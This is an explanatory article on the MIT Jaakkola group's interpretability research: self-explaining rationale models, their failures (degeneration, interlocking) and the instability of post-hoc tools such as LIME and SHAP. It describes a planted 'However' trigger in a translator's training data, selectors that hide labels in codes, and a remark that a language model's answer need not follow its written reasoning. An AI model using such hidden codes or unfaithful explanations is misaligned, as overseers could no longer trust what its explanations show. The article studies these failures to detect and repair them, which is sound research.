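# Rationales and Self-Explaining Neural Networks: The Interpretability Work of Tommi Jaakkola's Group at MIT

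## How a prediction can be explained, and who did this work

Interpretability research studies how to find out why a machine-learning model gave a particular output. Between 2016 and 2021, Tommi Jaakkola's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) worked on one part of this problem, how to provide a reliable explanation with a neural network's prediction. The group built networks that select a few words from a text and predict using only those words, and networks that predict using a weighted sum whose weights change from case to case. It also tested the explanation tools then in common use and found many unstable.

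Most of these models are classifiers, functions that take a list of numbers describing a case (such as the symptoms on a patient's chart or the brightness of each pixel in an image) and return a score for each possible label. Training adjusts the function's internal numbers, called parameters, until the scores match the known labels on a large set of examples. In a neural network, the parameters are spread across many layers of simple units, and each unit combines outputs from the previous layer. An engineer can print out every parameter and still not know why the network labelled one scan as cancer and the next as healthy.

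That is a serious defect for a doctor. Tao Lei, then a graduate student at MIT, said in MIT News' *Making computers explain themselves* in October 2016 that a major reason doctors distrust machine learning was that "there's no evidence". Courts have a similar problem with COMPAS, a proprietary score for the risk that a defendant will reoffend, which is used in bail decisions. The news organisation ProPublica reported racial bias in the scores, and Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) used the COMPAS data as a test case in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*. There is also a legal motive. Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?*, point to the right to explanation in the European Union's data protection regulation, which covers fully automated decisions.

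Explanations can also expose a model that gets the right answers for bad reasons. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe a medical dataset in which the patient's ID number correlated heavily with the answer in both the training and validation data. A model can score very well on such data by relying on the ID. Its accuracy would not reveal the problem, but a list of the features behind any one prediction would have the ID near the top.

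### A linear model explains itself

Some models need no separate explanation. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, use a formula that predicts a person's capital in ten years from two investments:

$$C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$$

Suppose someone puts $100,000 into the first investment and $1,000 into the second. The first returns 1.05 × $100,000 = $105,000 and the second returns 10 × $1,000 = $10,000, for a total of $115,000. Those two products fully explain the total. A list like this, with one number for how much each input feature contributed to the prediction, is called an *attribution*.

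Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola say linear models are easy to interpret because of three properties. The inputs are observed or measured, each coefficient has a sign and a size that apply to only one input, and each input's contribution is added separately to the total.

The coefficients show how much one more dollar in each investment would bring, which is 1.05 dollars in the first and ten in the second. This helps a saver decide where to put a spare dollar. The products show how much each investment contributed to the 115,000, and the first contributed more. In a linear model the coefficients are also the *gradient*, the rate at which the output changes when one input moves slightly and the others stay fixed, and this rate is the same for every saver.

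A deep network has no such fixed coefficients. An invented flu model with two inputs, fever and cough, might give a score of 0.1 to a patient with neither, 0.3 to one with fever alone, 0.2 to one with cough alone and 0.8 to one with both. Fever adds 0.2 without a cough and 0.6 with one, so it has no single weight. A network for images has interactions like this among many thousands of pixels, and its gradient differs from one image to the next. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, observed that a linear function can still approximate the network's score around any given image, with the gradient at that image as its coefficients. The approximation holds only near that image.

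### Explanations computed after training

Most explanation tools take this local approach. They are *post-hoc*, meaning that someone first trains a model without considering how to explain it, and a separate procedure then explains its predictions one at a time.

The best-known method is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced. It queries the model without needing access to its internals.

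1. Describe the case by on/off features that a person can read. For a text these are the words present; for an image, patches of similar pixels.
2. Make many variants of the case by switching off random sets of features, which means deleting words or greying out patches.
3. Run the model on every variant and record its score.
4. Give each variant a weight of $\exp(-D^2/\sigma^2)$, where $D$ is its distance from the original case and $\sigma$ sets how fast the weight falls off. Close variants count for more.
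5. Fit a linear model to the weighted scores, using at most $K$ features. Its coefficients are the explanation.

Ribeiro and colleagues tried this on a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out posts. For one post, LIME gave high weights to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. The classifier's high accuracy on that dataset would not have carried over to other texts.

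LIME's inventors acknowledge that it has limits. If a model labels sepia photographs "retro", a list of which image patches are present or absent cannot explain why. If the model is highly nonlinear even near the case being explained, no linear fit will be accurate. LIME also samples at random, so two runs on the same case can return different coefficients.

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, starts from a question in game theory: how should a team divide its winnings when the members' contributions depend on one another? Lloyd Shapley's answer was to let the members join one at a time, credit each with the change on arrival, and average over every possible order of joining. In the flu example, if fever joins first it earns 0.2 and cough then earns 0.5. If cough joins first it earns 0.1 and fever earns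 0.6. The averages are 0.4 for fever and 0.3 for cough, and they sum to 0.7, exactly the distance from the empty score of 0.1 to the full score of 0.8. For a set $F$ of features, the Shapley value of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\bigr]$$

where $f(S)$ is the model's output with only the features in $S$ present. The fraction is the share of all orderings in which exactly the members of $S$ arrive before $i$.

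Lundberg and Lee proved that, among attributions that add up in this way, only the Shapley values meet three conditions. The values must sum to the model's output, an absent feature must get zero, and a feature's value must not fall when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination. This is a strong argument for the method, but the values are hard to compute for two reasons. First, the number of subsets doubles with each added feature, so SHAP has to estimate the values from a sample of subsets, which it can do with a LIME-style weighted regression. Second, most models cannot run with an input missing, so SHAP averages the output over values that the absent feature might take.

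That averaging changes what the numbers mean. Suppose the average saver in the capital example puts 80,000 dollars into the first investment and 2,000 into the second. SHAP then credits the first investment with 1.05 × (100,000 − 80,000) = 21,000 and the second with 10 × (1,000 − 2,000) = −10,000. The second investment's contribution changes from positive to negative because SHAP compares this saver with the average saver instead of with somebody who invested nothing.

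Other post-hoc methods mostly use the network's internals, which is faster because one backward pass gives the gradient for every input feature. A *saliency map*, from Simonyan and colleagues, shows the absolute size of the gradient at each pixel. *Gradient times input* multiplies the signed gradient by the feature's value, just as a linear model multiplies coefficient by value. *Integrated gradients*, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline, such as a black image, to the actual input, then multiplies by the difference between the two. *Layer-wise relevance propagation*, which Bach, Binder and colleagues introduced in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2015), passes the output score back through the network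 layer by layer, dividing each unit's share among the units that fed it. *Occlusion*, which Zeiler and Fergus used in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), covers part of the input and records how far the score drops, so it needs no gradient.

On the capital formula, with a baseline of zero, all of these methods except saliency return 105,000 and 10,000. Ancona and colleagues proved that this agreement is specific to linear behaviour. They considered attributions that, for any group of features, sum to the change in output when that group is removed. None of the methods they analysed can satisfy this condition for groups of every size unless the model behaves linearly. In the flu model, for a patient with both symptoms, removing fever lowers the output by 0.6, removing cough lowers it by 0.5, and removing both lowers it by 0.7. No pair of attributions fits all three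 changes, so every method must fail to match at least one, and different methods miss different ones.

### Intelligible, faithful, stable

An explanation can therefore be good in one respect and poor in another, and Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola judge explanations on three separate counts.

One test of an explanation is whether people understand it. Ribeiro and colleagues doubt that anyone could tell from the weights of a linear model with hundreds of active features why it made a given prediction, even though such a model is transparent in principle. For this reason, LIME limits each explanation to $K$ features.

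*Faithfulness* is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model relied on. It is easy to mistake for plausibility. Ancona and colleagues describe a network classifying a handwritten zero, for which integrated gradients highlighted the empty middle of the digit and occlusion highlighted a more scattered set of pixels. A person would be tempted to prefer the first explanation because a zero has a hole in the middle. When the researchers deleted pixels in order of their supposed importance, the pixels chosen by occlusion changed the output more at first, and integrated gradients overtook it only after about 20 deletions. The pictures alone could not show which explanation was more faithful, and the result of the deletion test depended on how many pixels the researchers deleted.

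*Stability* means that similar inputs receive similar explanations. *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2018) gives two reasons to want it. First, an explanation meant to hold around a point should stay roughly constant near that point. Second, a doctor who has read the explanation for one patient may want to use it to anticipate the model's output for a very similar patient, which works only if the explanation also applies to the second patient.

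Stability can conflict with faithfulness, because a faithful explanation of an erratic model must also be erratic. A method that printed the same list for every patient would be perfectly stable but worthless. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola accept erratic explanations for an engineer who is debugging and needs to trace an output exactly to its input. For someone who wants to understand the disease as well as the model, they argue that the explanation should include only what the model uses consistently, and perhaps be more stable than the model itself.

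Post-hoc explanations can be unfaithful because they are separate from the model and may not match how it made its prediction. A *self-explaining* model avoids this problem by computing its prediction from the explanation it shows, but it has to be built and trained that way from the start. For a model already in use, a post-hoc explanation may be the only kind available.

### The people and the papers

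*Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016) introduced the group's first self-explaining design. One network, the generator, selects a few words from a text, and another, the predictor, makes its prediction using only those words. Regina Barzilay, an MIT computer scientist and Lei's thesis adviser, told MIT News that the need for justification went beyond medicine to any field where a wrong prediction has serious consequences. Jaakkola said that checking a model's reasons was useful, but that people might also want to influence its predictions. A layperson who knows nothing about training algorithms can still tell the model what would count as a good reason, which Jaakkola called "a different way of communicating with the model".

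David Alvarez-Melis, also at MIT, started with post-hoc explanations. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2017), in *A causal framework for explaining the predictions of black-box sequence-to-sequence models*, built an explainer called SOCRAT for models that turn one sentence into another, such as translation models. Like LIME, it perturbs the input and queries the model. A separate neural network generates variants of the input sentence, the translation model translates them, and a statistical model (a Bayesian logistic regression) estimates how much each input word raises the chance of each output word. SOCRAT then groups the words with the strongest links.

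To test whether SOCRAT could find a known fault, the two researchers planted one in a translator's training data. They took about 6,000 English–French sentence pairs in which the French used the informal *tu*, put "However" in front of the English, and added a million pairs without that word. The trained translator rendered a sentence beginning with "However" in the informal register, and SOCRAT showed a strong link from "However" to *tu*. Deleting "However" switched the translation to the formal register. On Microsoft's commercial translator, SOCRAT linked "doctor" to *ce*, the masculine form of "this", and "charming" to the feminine *danseuse*, though the English sentences specified no gender.

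The method depends on the quality of its variants, which get worse as the perturbation grows. One variant of "Students said they looked forward to his class" was "What having they: visit to his language?" A translator's output for that variant is weak evidence of how it handles the original.

Both 2018 papers followed from this work. *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* measured the stability of LIME, SHAP and the five other methods above, and *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* proposed a network whose training objective includes stability. From 2019 to 2021 Jaakkola worked on the failures of the 2016 design with Mo Yu, Shiyu Chang and Yang Zhang, then researchers at IBM. Jaakkola lists the group's current projects as the generative design of proteins and other drug molecules, reasoning in language models, and game-theoretic models of prediction.

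## Rationales: predicting from a few selected words

Lei and colleagues introduce their design with a beer review whose writer gave the beer five stars for its look. The review also covers taste, aroma and carbonation. In their view, a good model should predict the five stars from one phrase, "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color", and show that phrase to the user. The selected words are called a *rationale*. Selecting them is part of how the model makes its prediction, unlike an explanation from LIME, which appeared in the same year. The model is trained using only the star ratings, without anyone marking which words it should select.

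### Training the generator and the predictor together

The *generator* reads the whole text and gives each word a probability of selection. A random draw from those probabilities produces a mask $z$, with a 1 for each selected word and a 0 for every other word. The *predictor* (the 2016 paper calls it the encoder) receives only the selected words and outputs a rating, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. For a text $x$ with true rating $y$, the cost of a mask is

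$$\text{cost}(z,x,y) = \|\text{pred}(z,x) - y\|^2 + \lambda_1 \sum_t z_t + \lambda_2 \sum_t |z_t - z_{t-1}|$$

The squared error is low only if the selected words are enough to make the prediction. The $\lambda_1$ term adds a fixed amount for every selected word. The $\lambda_2$ term adds an amount for every switch between selected and unselected words, so the penalty is smaller for a phrase than for the same number of scattered words.

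In the beer experiments, $\lambda_1$ was between 0.0002 and 0.0004, and $\lambda_2$ was twice as large. With values of 0.0003 and 0.0006, selecting three adjacent words in the middle of a review involves two switches and adds a penalty of 3 × 0.0003 + 2 × 0.0006 = 0.0021. Selecting three scattered words involves six switches and adds a penalty of 3 × 0.0003 + 6 × 0.0006 = 0.0045. The difference, 0.0024, equals the squared error of a prediction that is off by about a quarter of a star.

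Both networks minimise the expected cost over all the masks that the generator might draw. An average review has 145 words and therefore $2^{145}$ possible masks, far too many to add up. Because the derivative of $\log p$ is the derivative of $p$ divided by $p$, the gradient for the generator's parameters $\theta$ becomes

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial \theta} \sum_z \text{cost}(z)\, p(z|x) = \sum_z p(z|x)\, \text{cost}(z)\, \frac{\partial \log p(z|x)}{\partial \theta}$$

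The right-hand side is again an average over the generator's own masks, so a handful of sampled masks gives a usable estimate. Each training step pushes down the probability of the sampled masks in proportion to their loss, so a mask with a loss of 0.03 is pushed down three times as hard as one with a loss of 0.01. The estimate is noisy, and much of the later work on these models is about making training more stable.

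### The beer-review test

The reviews come from the website BeerAdvocate. For 994 of them, human annotators had marked which aspect of the beer each sentence discusses. Lei and colleagues used these as a test set and measured precision, the share of selected words that lie in sentences about the right aspect. They compared two versions of the generator against an attention model, which computes a weight for every word, and a support vector machine (SVM), a linear model over single words and word pairs. Each word's selection does not depend on the other selections in the independent version of the generator, but depends on the selections already made in the recurrent version.

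| Method | Appearance | Smell | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 38.3% | 21.6% | 24.9% |
| Attention model | 80.6% | 88.4% | 65.3% |
| Generator, independent | 94.8% | 93.8% | 79.3% |
| Generator, recurrent | 96.3% | 95.1% | 80.2% |

All four methods selected about the same amount of text, 13–14% of the words for appearance and 7% for the other two aspects.

These results are strong, but this precision score measures only where the selected words appear, so a comma in a sentence about smell counts as a correct choice.

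The training data also made the task easier. Ratings for different aspects of a beer have an average correlation of 63.5%, so a sentence praising the taste is good evidence about the look. To weaken the correlation, Lei and colleagues predicted each aspect's rating from the other ratings with a linear regression and kept the 80,000 to 90,000 reviews where the regression's error was largest. *Invariant Rationalization* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) trained the same design on 10,000 reviews with highly correlated ratings, and the design's precision for appearance was 13.5% with ten-word rationales. The paper also replaced the star ratings with positive and negative labels, which makes the task harder. That change accounts for little of the drop, because *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (Yu, Chang and colleagues, 2019) reported 86.1% with such labels and decorrelated reviews.

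Lei and colleagues also tested the method on finding similar questions in the AskUbuntu forum. Rationales with 11.6% of the words reached a mean average precision (a ranking score out of 100) of 54.6 on the test set, compared with 53.0 for full question bodies and 60.0 for titles.

### Degeneration

A model can do well on this objective with rationales that explain nothing, a failure Yu and colleagues call *degeneration*. In their example with two labels, the generator selects only the first word of every negative text and only the last word of every positive one. The predictor can then label every text correctly from the word's position, ignoring its meaning, while the rationales stay as short as possible.

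The length penalty makes this strategy more attractive. At the rates above, the penalty is at most 0.0015 for a single word, compared with 0.0021 for a three-word phrase that actually supports the label. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) proves a general version of this. Suppose the input fully determines the label and there are at least as many features as labels. Then a selector trained jointly with a predictor under a length penalty will, at the optimum, select at most one feature, because the choice of feature is enough to encode the label.

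Yu and colleagues also found what looks like degeneration in a trained model. They ran the 2016 design on short passages about appearance, with tight limits on length. For one positive review, it selected "dark-brown/black color" and left out the "huge tan head" and the "thick lacing". Most such passages begin with the colour, so the generator could use some colour words to signal a positive label and others to signal a negative one. Accuracy was 76.4%, compared with 82.3% for a model that read the full passage. This evidence is not conclusive, since drinkers may also prefer some colours.

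Degeneration undermines a guarantee that researchers often claim for these models, that an unselected word cannot contribute to the prediction. Yu and colleagues (2021) call this "certification of exclusion" in *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization*. The guarantee holds for the predictor, which never receives unselected words, but not for the model as a whole, because the generator reads the full text. In the first-word/last-word scheme, a word like "delicious" in the middle of a review determines the prediction by determining which end of the review the generator selects, yet it never appears in the rationale.

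Later work describes subtler codes. In an example from *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020), the word "good" is crucial to a model's output for both "The movie is very good" and "The movie is not good", but the model selects it in neither. A proof in *Hide&Seek* (2026) uses a selector that omits a feature exactly when its value falls in a certain range, so the predictor can infer from the omission that the value is in that range.

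### Checking the words left out

To fix this, Yu and colleagues proposed in 2019 adding a third network, the *complement predictor*, which predicts the label from the *complement*, the words outside the rationale. If the generator has selected only the first or last word, every opinion in the review is still in the complement, and the complement predictor can easily predict the label. They trained all three networks together.

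1. The predictor learns to predict the label from the rationale, with loss $L_p$.
2. The complement predictor learns to predict the label from the complement, with loss $L_c$.
3. The generator learns to make $L_p$ small while paying a penalty of $\max(L_p - L_c + h,\, 0)$, which vanishes only when the complement predictor does worse than the predictor by a margin $h$. Limits on length and on the number of separate pieces still apply.

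In the experiments, the 2016 design reached 82.1% accuracy on appearance using 10% of the words, against 87.6% for a classifier that read the full text. To close the gap, Yu and colleagues first trained a full-text classifier and gave its predicted label to the generator as an extra input. Accuracy rose to 87.1%, but precision fell from 86.1% to 68.4%, as one would expect if the generator had begun to encode the label it received. Adding the complement predictor brought precision back to 85.7% and lowered accuracy by about one point, to 86.2%.

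Adding the third network to the plain 2016 design barely changed precision, which rose from 86.1% to 86.5%, but it improved coverage. Rationales containing 20% of the words included 85.2% of the annotated text, up from 80.0%.

The repair also left a good deal of evidence outside the rationale. On the short appearance passages, the complement alone still predicted the right label 73.6% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. When Yu and colleagues showed people reviews with the rationale blanked out, readers said they could not tell the sentiment in 54.0% of cases when the full new model had chosen the rationale, and in 43.5% when the 2016 design had.

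### Interlocking

Even without a code, joint training can settle on the wrong words. The predictor learns only from what the generator selects, and the generator learns only from how well the predictor does. Yu and colleagues (2021) call the resulting trap *interlocking* and illustrate it with a text of two sentences, of which sentence 1 is the more informative. The two networks share the same payoff, the negative of the loss:

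| | Predictor fitted to sentence 1 | Predictor fitted to sentence 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Generator selects sentence 1 | −1 | −10 |
| Generator selects sentence 2 | −20 | −2 |

Suppose both networks happen to start on sentence 2, with a payoff of −2. If only the generator switches to sentence 1, the payoff drops to −10 because the predictor has not been trained on that sentence. If only the predictor switches, the payoff drops to −20. Since neither network can improve the payoff by switching alone, the pair stays at −2, even though the payoff would be −1 if both switched.

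The trap arises because, as Yu and colleagues proved, the loss is a concave function of the selection probabilities once the predictor has fully adapted to the generator. With two sentences to choose from, its graph is an arch with a low point at each end, where the generator always selects sentence 1 or always selects sentence 2, and gradient descent can lead to either one.

Their remedy, A2R (attention-to-rationale), adds a second predictor that receives all the sentences, weighted by the generator's probabilities, so it can still learn that a neglected sentence is useful. The generator trains through this attention-based predictor, with a penalty when the two predictors disagree. After training, only the original predictor is used, which receives only the selected sentences.

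To provoke interlocking, the researchers added a punctuation mark to the start of each review that matched the label 80% of the time. On the smell aspect, the 2016 design then selected the first sentence in 99.9% of test reviews. Its F1 score, which combines precision and coverage, was 3.4 out of 100, compared with 53.2 for A2R. The failure was hard to detect from accuracy, which was 83.3% for the 2016 design and 85.8% for A2R. A2R's gains were smaller on ordinary beer reviews. F1 rose from 51.0 to 58.0 for palate and from 65.9 to 70.0 for smell, and it stayed level for appearance, where the researchers had seen no severe interlocking. A2R also failed when the researchers pretrained the predictor for 20 rounds on first sentences alone, with both designs scoring 0.6 on palate.

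The same group also revised what a rationale should contain. In *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization* (2019), Chang, Zhang and colleagues trained generators to find separate evidence for each possible label, so that one beer review yields evidence both for and against a positive rating. In 2020, Chang and colleagues introduced invariant rationalization, which looks for words whose relation to the label stays the same across groups of training data. It selected planted punctuation in none of the test film reviews, whereas the 2016 design selected it in 78%.

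### Is a rationale an explanation?

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola remarked in 2018 that a rationale shows which words the predictor used but not how it used them. Zheng, Booth and colleagues, also from MIT's computer science laboratory, raised a broader objection in *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* (2021). Their example starts with a black-box classifier that reads the whole text. A selector then picks the first word if the classifier's output is positive and the first two words if it is negative. A second classifier learns to recover the output from the selection. The resulting system has the form of a rationale model but is as accurate and as opaque as the black box.

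A complement predictor does not prevent this. The selector can output all the relevant words, with the one- or two-word cue among them, and the final classifier can use only the cue. The complement then contains nothing useful, and the rationale looks more sensible than before. Zheng and colleagues conclude that a rationale is worth little unless one also understands how the selector chose it.

They then tested how predictably trained selectors choose words. In sentences from film reviews, they replaced single words with near-synonyms, such as "slice" for "piece", and kept the cases where the model's prediction did not change. The selection changed in 22.6% of these cases for a model trained with the 2016 sampling method, and in 33.5% for a more accurate model with a smoother form of selection. In the more accurate model, over 70% of the changes affected words other than the replaced one.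 Graduate students who knew machine learning studied ten of a model's decisions and then tried to match rationales to original and altered sentences. They got 45 of 80 right, close to chance.

The black-box construction proves that the architecture alone does not guarantee insight, but it does not show that ordinary training produces such a selector. Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, came closer to showing how that could happen. They had a generator select a random 10% of each beer review and trained a predictor on these fragments, which reached about 95% accuracy on the training data. A predictor trained on full reviews scored only about 58% on the same fragments, so the fragments contained little real sentiment. The first predictor did not maintain its accuracy on new reviews, which suggests it had memorised accidental patterns in the selected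 text. This still affects training, because the generator learns from the predictor's success and will select more of whatever meaningless pattern the predictor has picked up.

Their remedy is to add another selecting network, the attacker. If the predictor associates full stops with positive reviews, the attacker can select a full stop from a negative review and flip the prediction to positive. The attacker is trained to find such selections, and the predictor is trained to output 50–50 when it receives them. The predictor should still be able to use genuine evidence, since positive phrases occur more often in positive reviews than in negative ones.

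Adding the attacker to the 2016 design raised F1 in all nine beer settings (three aspects at three rationale lengths). The gains ranged from 0.9 to 9.0 points, with the largest, from 48.8 to 57.8, for appearance with 10% of the words. Attackers succeeded at a high rate without the remedy, which is evidence that trained predictors rely on meaningless patterns. The remedy cut the attackers' success rate to around 50%. Liu and colleagues ran each text experiment with a single random seed, so the smallest gains could be noise, and the consistent direction across settings is better evidence than any one figure.

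The basic design is still in use. In *Learn from A Rationalist*, Dai and Goebel (2026) train a small generator and predictor to imitate the selections and predictions of a larger pair, and report better accuracy for the small models on film reviews and images. They repeat the claim that the design guarantees faithful explanations. Zheng and colleagues had used the same kind of imitation to argue that a selector trained to copy an opaque one is just as opaque, even though it appears harmless. If the larger pair has developed a code, the smaller pair can learn it too.

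Even so, a predictor given only the rationale has to base its answer on it, whereas a current language model's answer doesn't have to depend on the reasoning it writes out.

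## Testing whether similar inputs get similar explanations

Most neural networks in use have no generator to select their evidence, and people explain them with post-hoc tools such as LIME and saliency maps. In *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola tested whether these tools give similar explanations for similar inputs.

Jaakkola's group wanted an explanation to hold for inputs near the one it explains, so that people could use it to predict the model's output there. If the explanation is the gradient, and the gradient changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, then a linear prediction made from one point is wrong by at most $\frac{L}{2}d^2$ at distance $d$. With $L = 10$, the error is at most 0.0125 at a distance of 0.05, but it could be as large as 1.25 at a distance of 0.5.

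### The local Lipschitz estimate

Write $e(x)$ for the list of attributions that a method gives for input $x$. The *local Lipschitz estimate* is the largest ratio, found near $x_i$, of change in the explanation to change in the input:

$$\hat{L}(x_i) = \max_{x_j \in B_\epsilon(x_i)} \frac{\|e(x_i) - e(x_j)\|_2}{\|x_i - x_j\|_2}$$

Here $B_\epsilon(x_i)$ is the set of inputs within $\epsilon$ of $x_i$. (The paper prints "argmax", which would return the neighbouring input instead of the ratio.) Suppose two inputs 0.05 apart have attributions (0.6, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.4). The attributions differ by 0.4 and −0.3, a distance of 0.5, so the ratio is 0.5 / 0.05 = 10.

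Some data can't be changed by small amounts. In the COMPAS records, for example, a charge is either a felony or a misdemeanour. For such data, the two researchers use a second version of the estimate, which takes the maximum only over real data points within $\epsilon$ of $x_i$.

They tested LIME, SHAP, saliency maps, gradient times input, integrated gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation and occlusion. To make the search easier, they let every feature change by up to $\epsilon = 0.1$ at once, which allows a total distance of up to 2.8 on a handwritten digit of 784 pixels. They searched for the worst neighbour with Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results so far to choose the next input to try, and allowed up to 200 queries, or 40 for the slower LIME and SHAP. A search this short can miss the worst neighbour, which tends to make a method look more stable than it is. This effect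 was largest for LIME and SHAP.

### What the tests found

On an artificial dataset with two features, LIME and SHAP gave stable explanations of a linear classifier. For a small neural network on the same data, their explanations varied considerably between neighbouring points, and LIME's often differed from SHAP's.

For standard tabular datasets, the researchers used random forests as the models and tested only LIME and SHAP. In the Boston housing data, they found two almost identical inputs with considerably different explanations. For COMPAS, they used logistic regression and compared pairs from about 600 real test cases.

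The researchers tested all seven methods on a network that classifies handwritten digits. They first added random noise to a digit. The predicted probability barely changed, but the explanations varied, and those from LIME and occlusion changed dramatically. The researchers then searched for worst-case changes to the input, which affected every method, LIME most of all. LIME scores whole patches of an image and keeps only a few, so a small change can add an entire patch to the explanation or remove one.

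The last model was a ResNet, a deep network that classifies photographs. For a picture of a bull mastiff, the search found a version that looks almost the same. The model's probability for the correct breed fell only from 0.7308 to 0.7307, but the saliency map changed markedly. The search was too slow to run on more than a few large images.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola concluded that most of the methods are unstable and that perturbation methods are less stable than gradient methods. The evidence for the second conclusion comes mainly from the test on digits, where all seven methods explained the same model.

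### Unstable tools and unstable models

A faithful explanation of an erratic model has to vary, so a high score could come from the tool or from the model. The two researchers discuss a classifier that relies partly on background noise, and only for some images. They answer that whether an explanation should include the noise depends on the explanation's purpose. This is a reasonable view of what users should want, but it does not show whether the tool or the model caused a high score. *There is More to Attention* (2025) makes this criticism and favours a measure called Local Surrogate Stability, which penalises an explanation only if it changes while the model's behaviour stays the same.

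Even the dog photograph is ambiguous, because its two saliency maps can both be accurate reports of the network's gradient. The function $f(x) = x + 0.001\sin(1000x)$ shows how this can happen. It stays within 0.001 of a straight line, but its gradient, $1 + \cos(1000x)$, swings between 2 and 0 over a distance of about 0.003. If both maps are accurate, the fault lies in using the gradient at one point to explain a prediction. Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, trace such irregular gradients to ordinary training, which does nothing to keep them smooth.

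Random forests make the problem worse because they average many decision trees, and each tree's output is constant within a region and jumps at its border. Suppose a forest with one input returns 0.3 just below a threshold and 0.7 just above it. SHAP values sum to the difference between the output and the average output, so the attribution must also jump by 0.4. If two inputs on either side of the threshold are 0.001 apart, the ratio of the change in attribution to the change in input is 400, even though the SHAP values are correct. The formula does not require the prediction to stay the same, so some of the instability in the tabular tests may come from the forests.

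Other jumps clearly come from the tool. In *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019), Zhang, Song and colleagues ran LIME 100 times on one input to a random forest, and the top features changed between runs. If sampling alone moves the attributions by 0.1, two inputs 0.001 apart will have a ratio of 100. The 2018 paper doesn't describe any repeated runs that would separate this noise from a response to the input. The noise varies by case. On a forest trained to imitate COMPAS scores, Zhang and colleagues found little variation over 50 runs. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) proposes measuring the noise by checking how much the features' scores overlap across repeated runs.

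### Stable is not the same as accurate

The score also depends on the scale of the attributions. Dividing every attribution by ten divides the score by ten, though the explanation is just as unstable. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola compare scores across methods but do not describe putting the attributions on a common scale first. The methods naturally produce attributions on different scales. For a pixel with brightness 0.1 and gradient 2, saliency gives 2 and gradient times input gives 0.2.

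This can reverse a ranking. Myana and colleagues measured both the raw ratio and a relative version, which divides the change in the explanation by the explanation's size and the change in the input by the input's size. They compared integrated gradients with SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. On the ResNet101 network, SmoothGrad was more stable by the raw ratio (0.0062 against 0.0307) but less stable by the relative one (102.3 against 30.3). The 2018 ranking of perturbation and gradient methods is therefore weak evidence. The dog photograph is stronger evidence, because no change of units would make its two saliency maps match. Vascotto and colleagues avoid the problem with a score that always lies between 0 and 1, and they test it on perturbed inputs that resemble real data.

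No choice of units fixes the other weakness, which is that a constant explanation scores a perfect zero. A stability score therefore needs a measure of accuracy beside it, and for most models nobody knows the true attributions. Rahnama, Bütepage and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models*, chose models for which they are known. In logistic regression, the logarithm of the odds is a sum of weight times feature value, so each product is that feature's true contribution. The researchers compared LIME, SHAP and local permutation importance (LPI), which replaces a feature's value with values from other cases and averages the change in output. These are averages over 20 datasets:

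| Logistic regression | LIME | SHAP | LPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local Lipschitz estimate (lower is more stable) | 2.17 | 0.172 | 0.191 |
| Rank correlation with true attributions, standardised features | 0.497 | 0.396 | 0.55 |
| Rank correlation with true attributions, min-max scaled features | 0.15 | 0.397 | 0.165 |

With standardised features, LIME was by far the least stable of the three methods, but it was the most accurate on two of the three accuracy measures, Euclidean and cosine similarity. On the third, rank correlation, LPI came first, LIME second and SHAP last. The accuracy rankings are sensitive to how the features are scaled. When the researchers rescaled them to a fixed range instead, SHAP was the most accurate method on every measure.

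Rahnama and colleagues conclude that stability and accuracy are separate properties, and the table at least shows that one cannot substitute for the other. For the stability figures, the researchers used only three neighbours per case and made them by adding noise as large as a feature's normal spread, so they did not test small changes. The true attributions also change, by the feature's weight for each unit of change in the feature, so even a perfectly accurate method would not score zero.

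### Smoothing the explanation

One remedy is to average over nearby inputs. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021) studied SmoothGrad and a simplified LIME called C-LIME in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*. C-LIME draws noisy copies of the input from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$ and fits a linear model to the outputs, without distance weights or a limit on the number of features. It also skips a step in LIME's standard software, sorting numerical features into bins, that can itself cause jumps in the explanations.

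The researchers proved that, with unlimited samples, SmoothGrad and C-LIME return the same explanation. Each feature's attribution is the covariance between that feature and the model's output across the noisy copies, divided by $\sigma^2$. They also proved that this explanation has bounded instability. For any two inputs, the ratio of change in the explanation to change in the input is at most

$$L = \frac{\max \|\nabla f\|}{\sigma}$$

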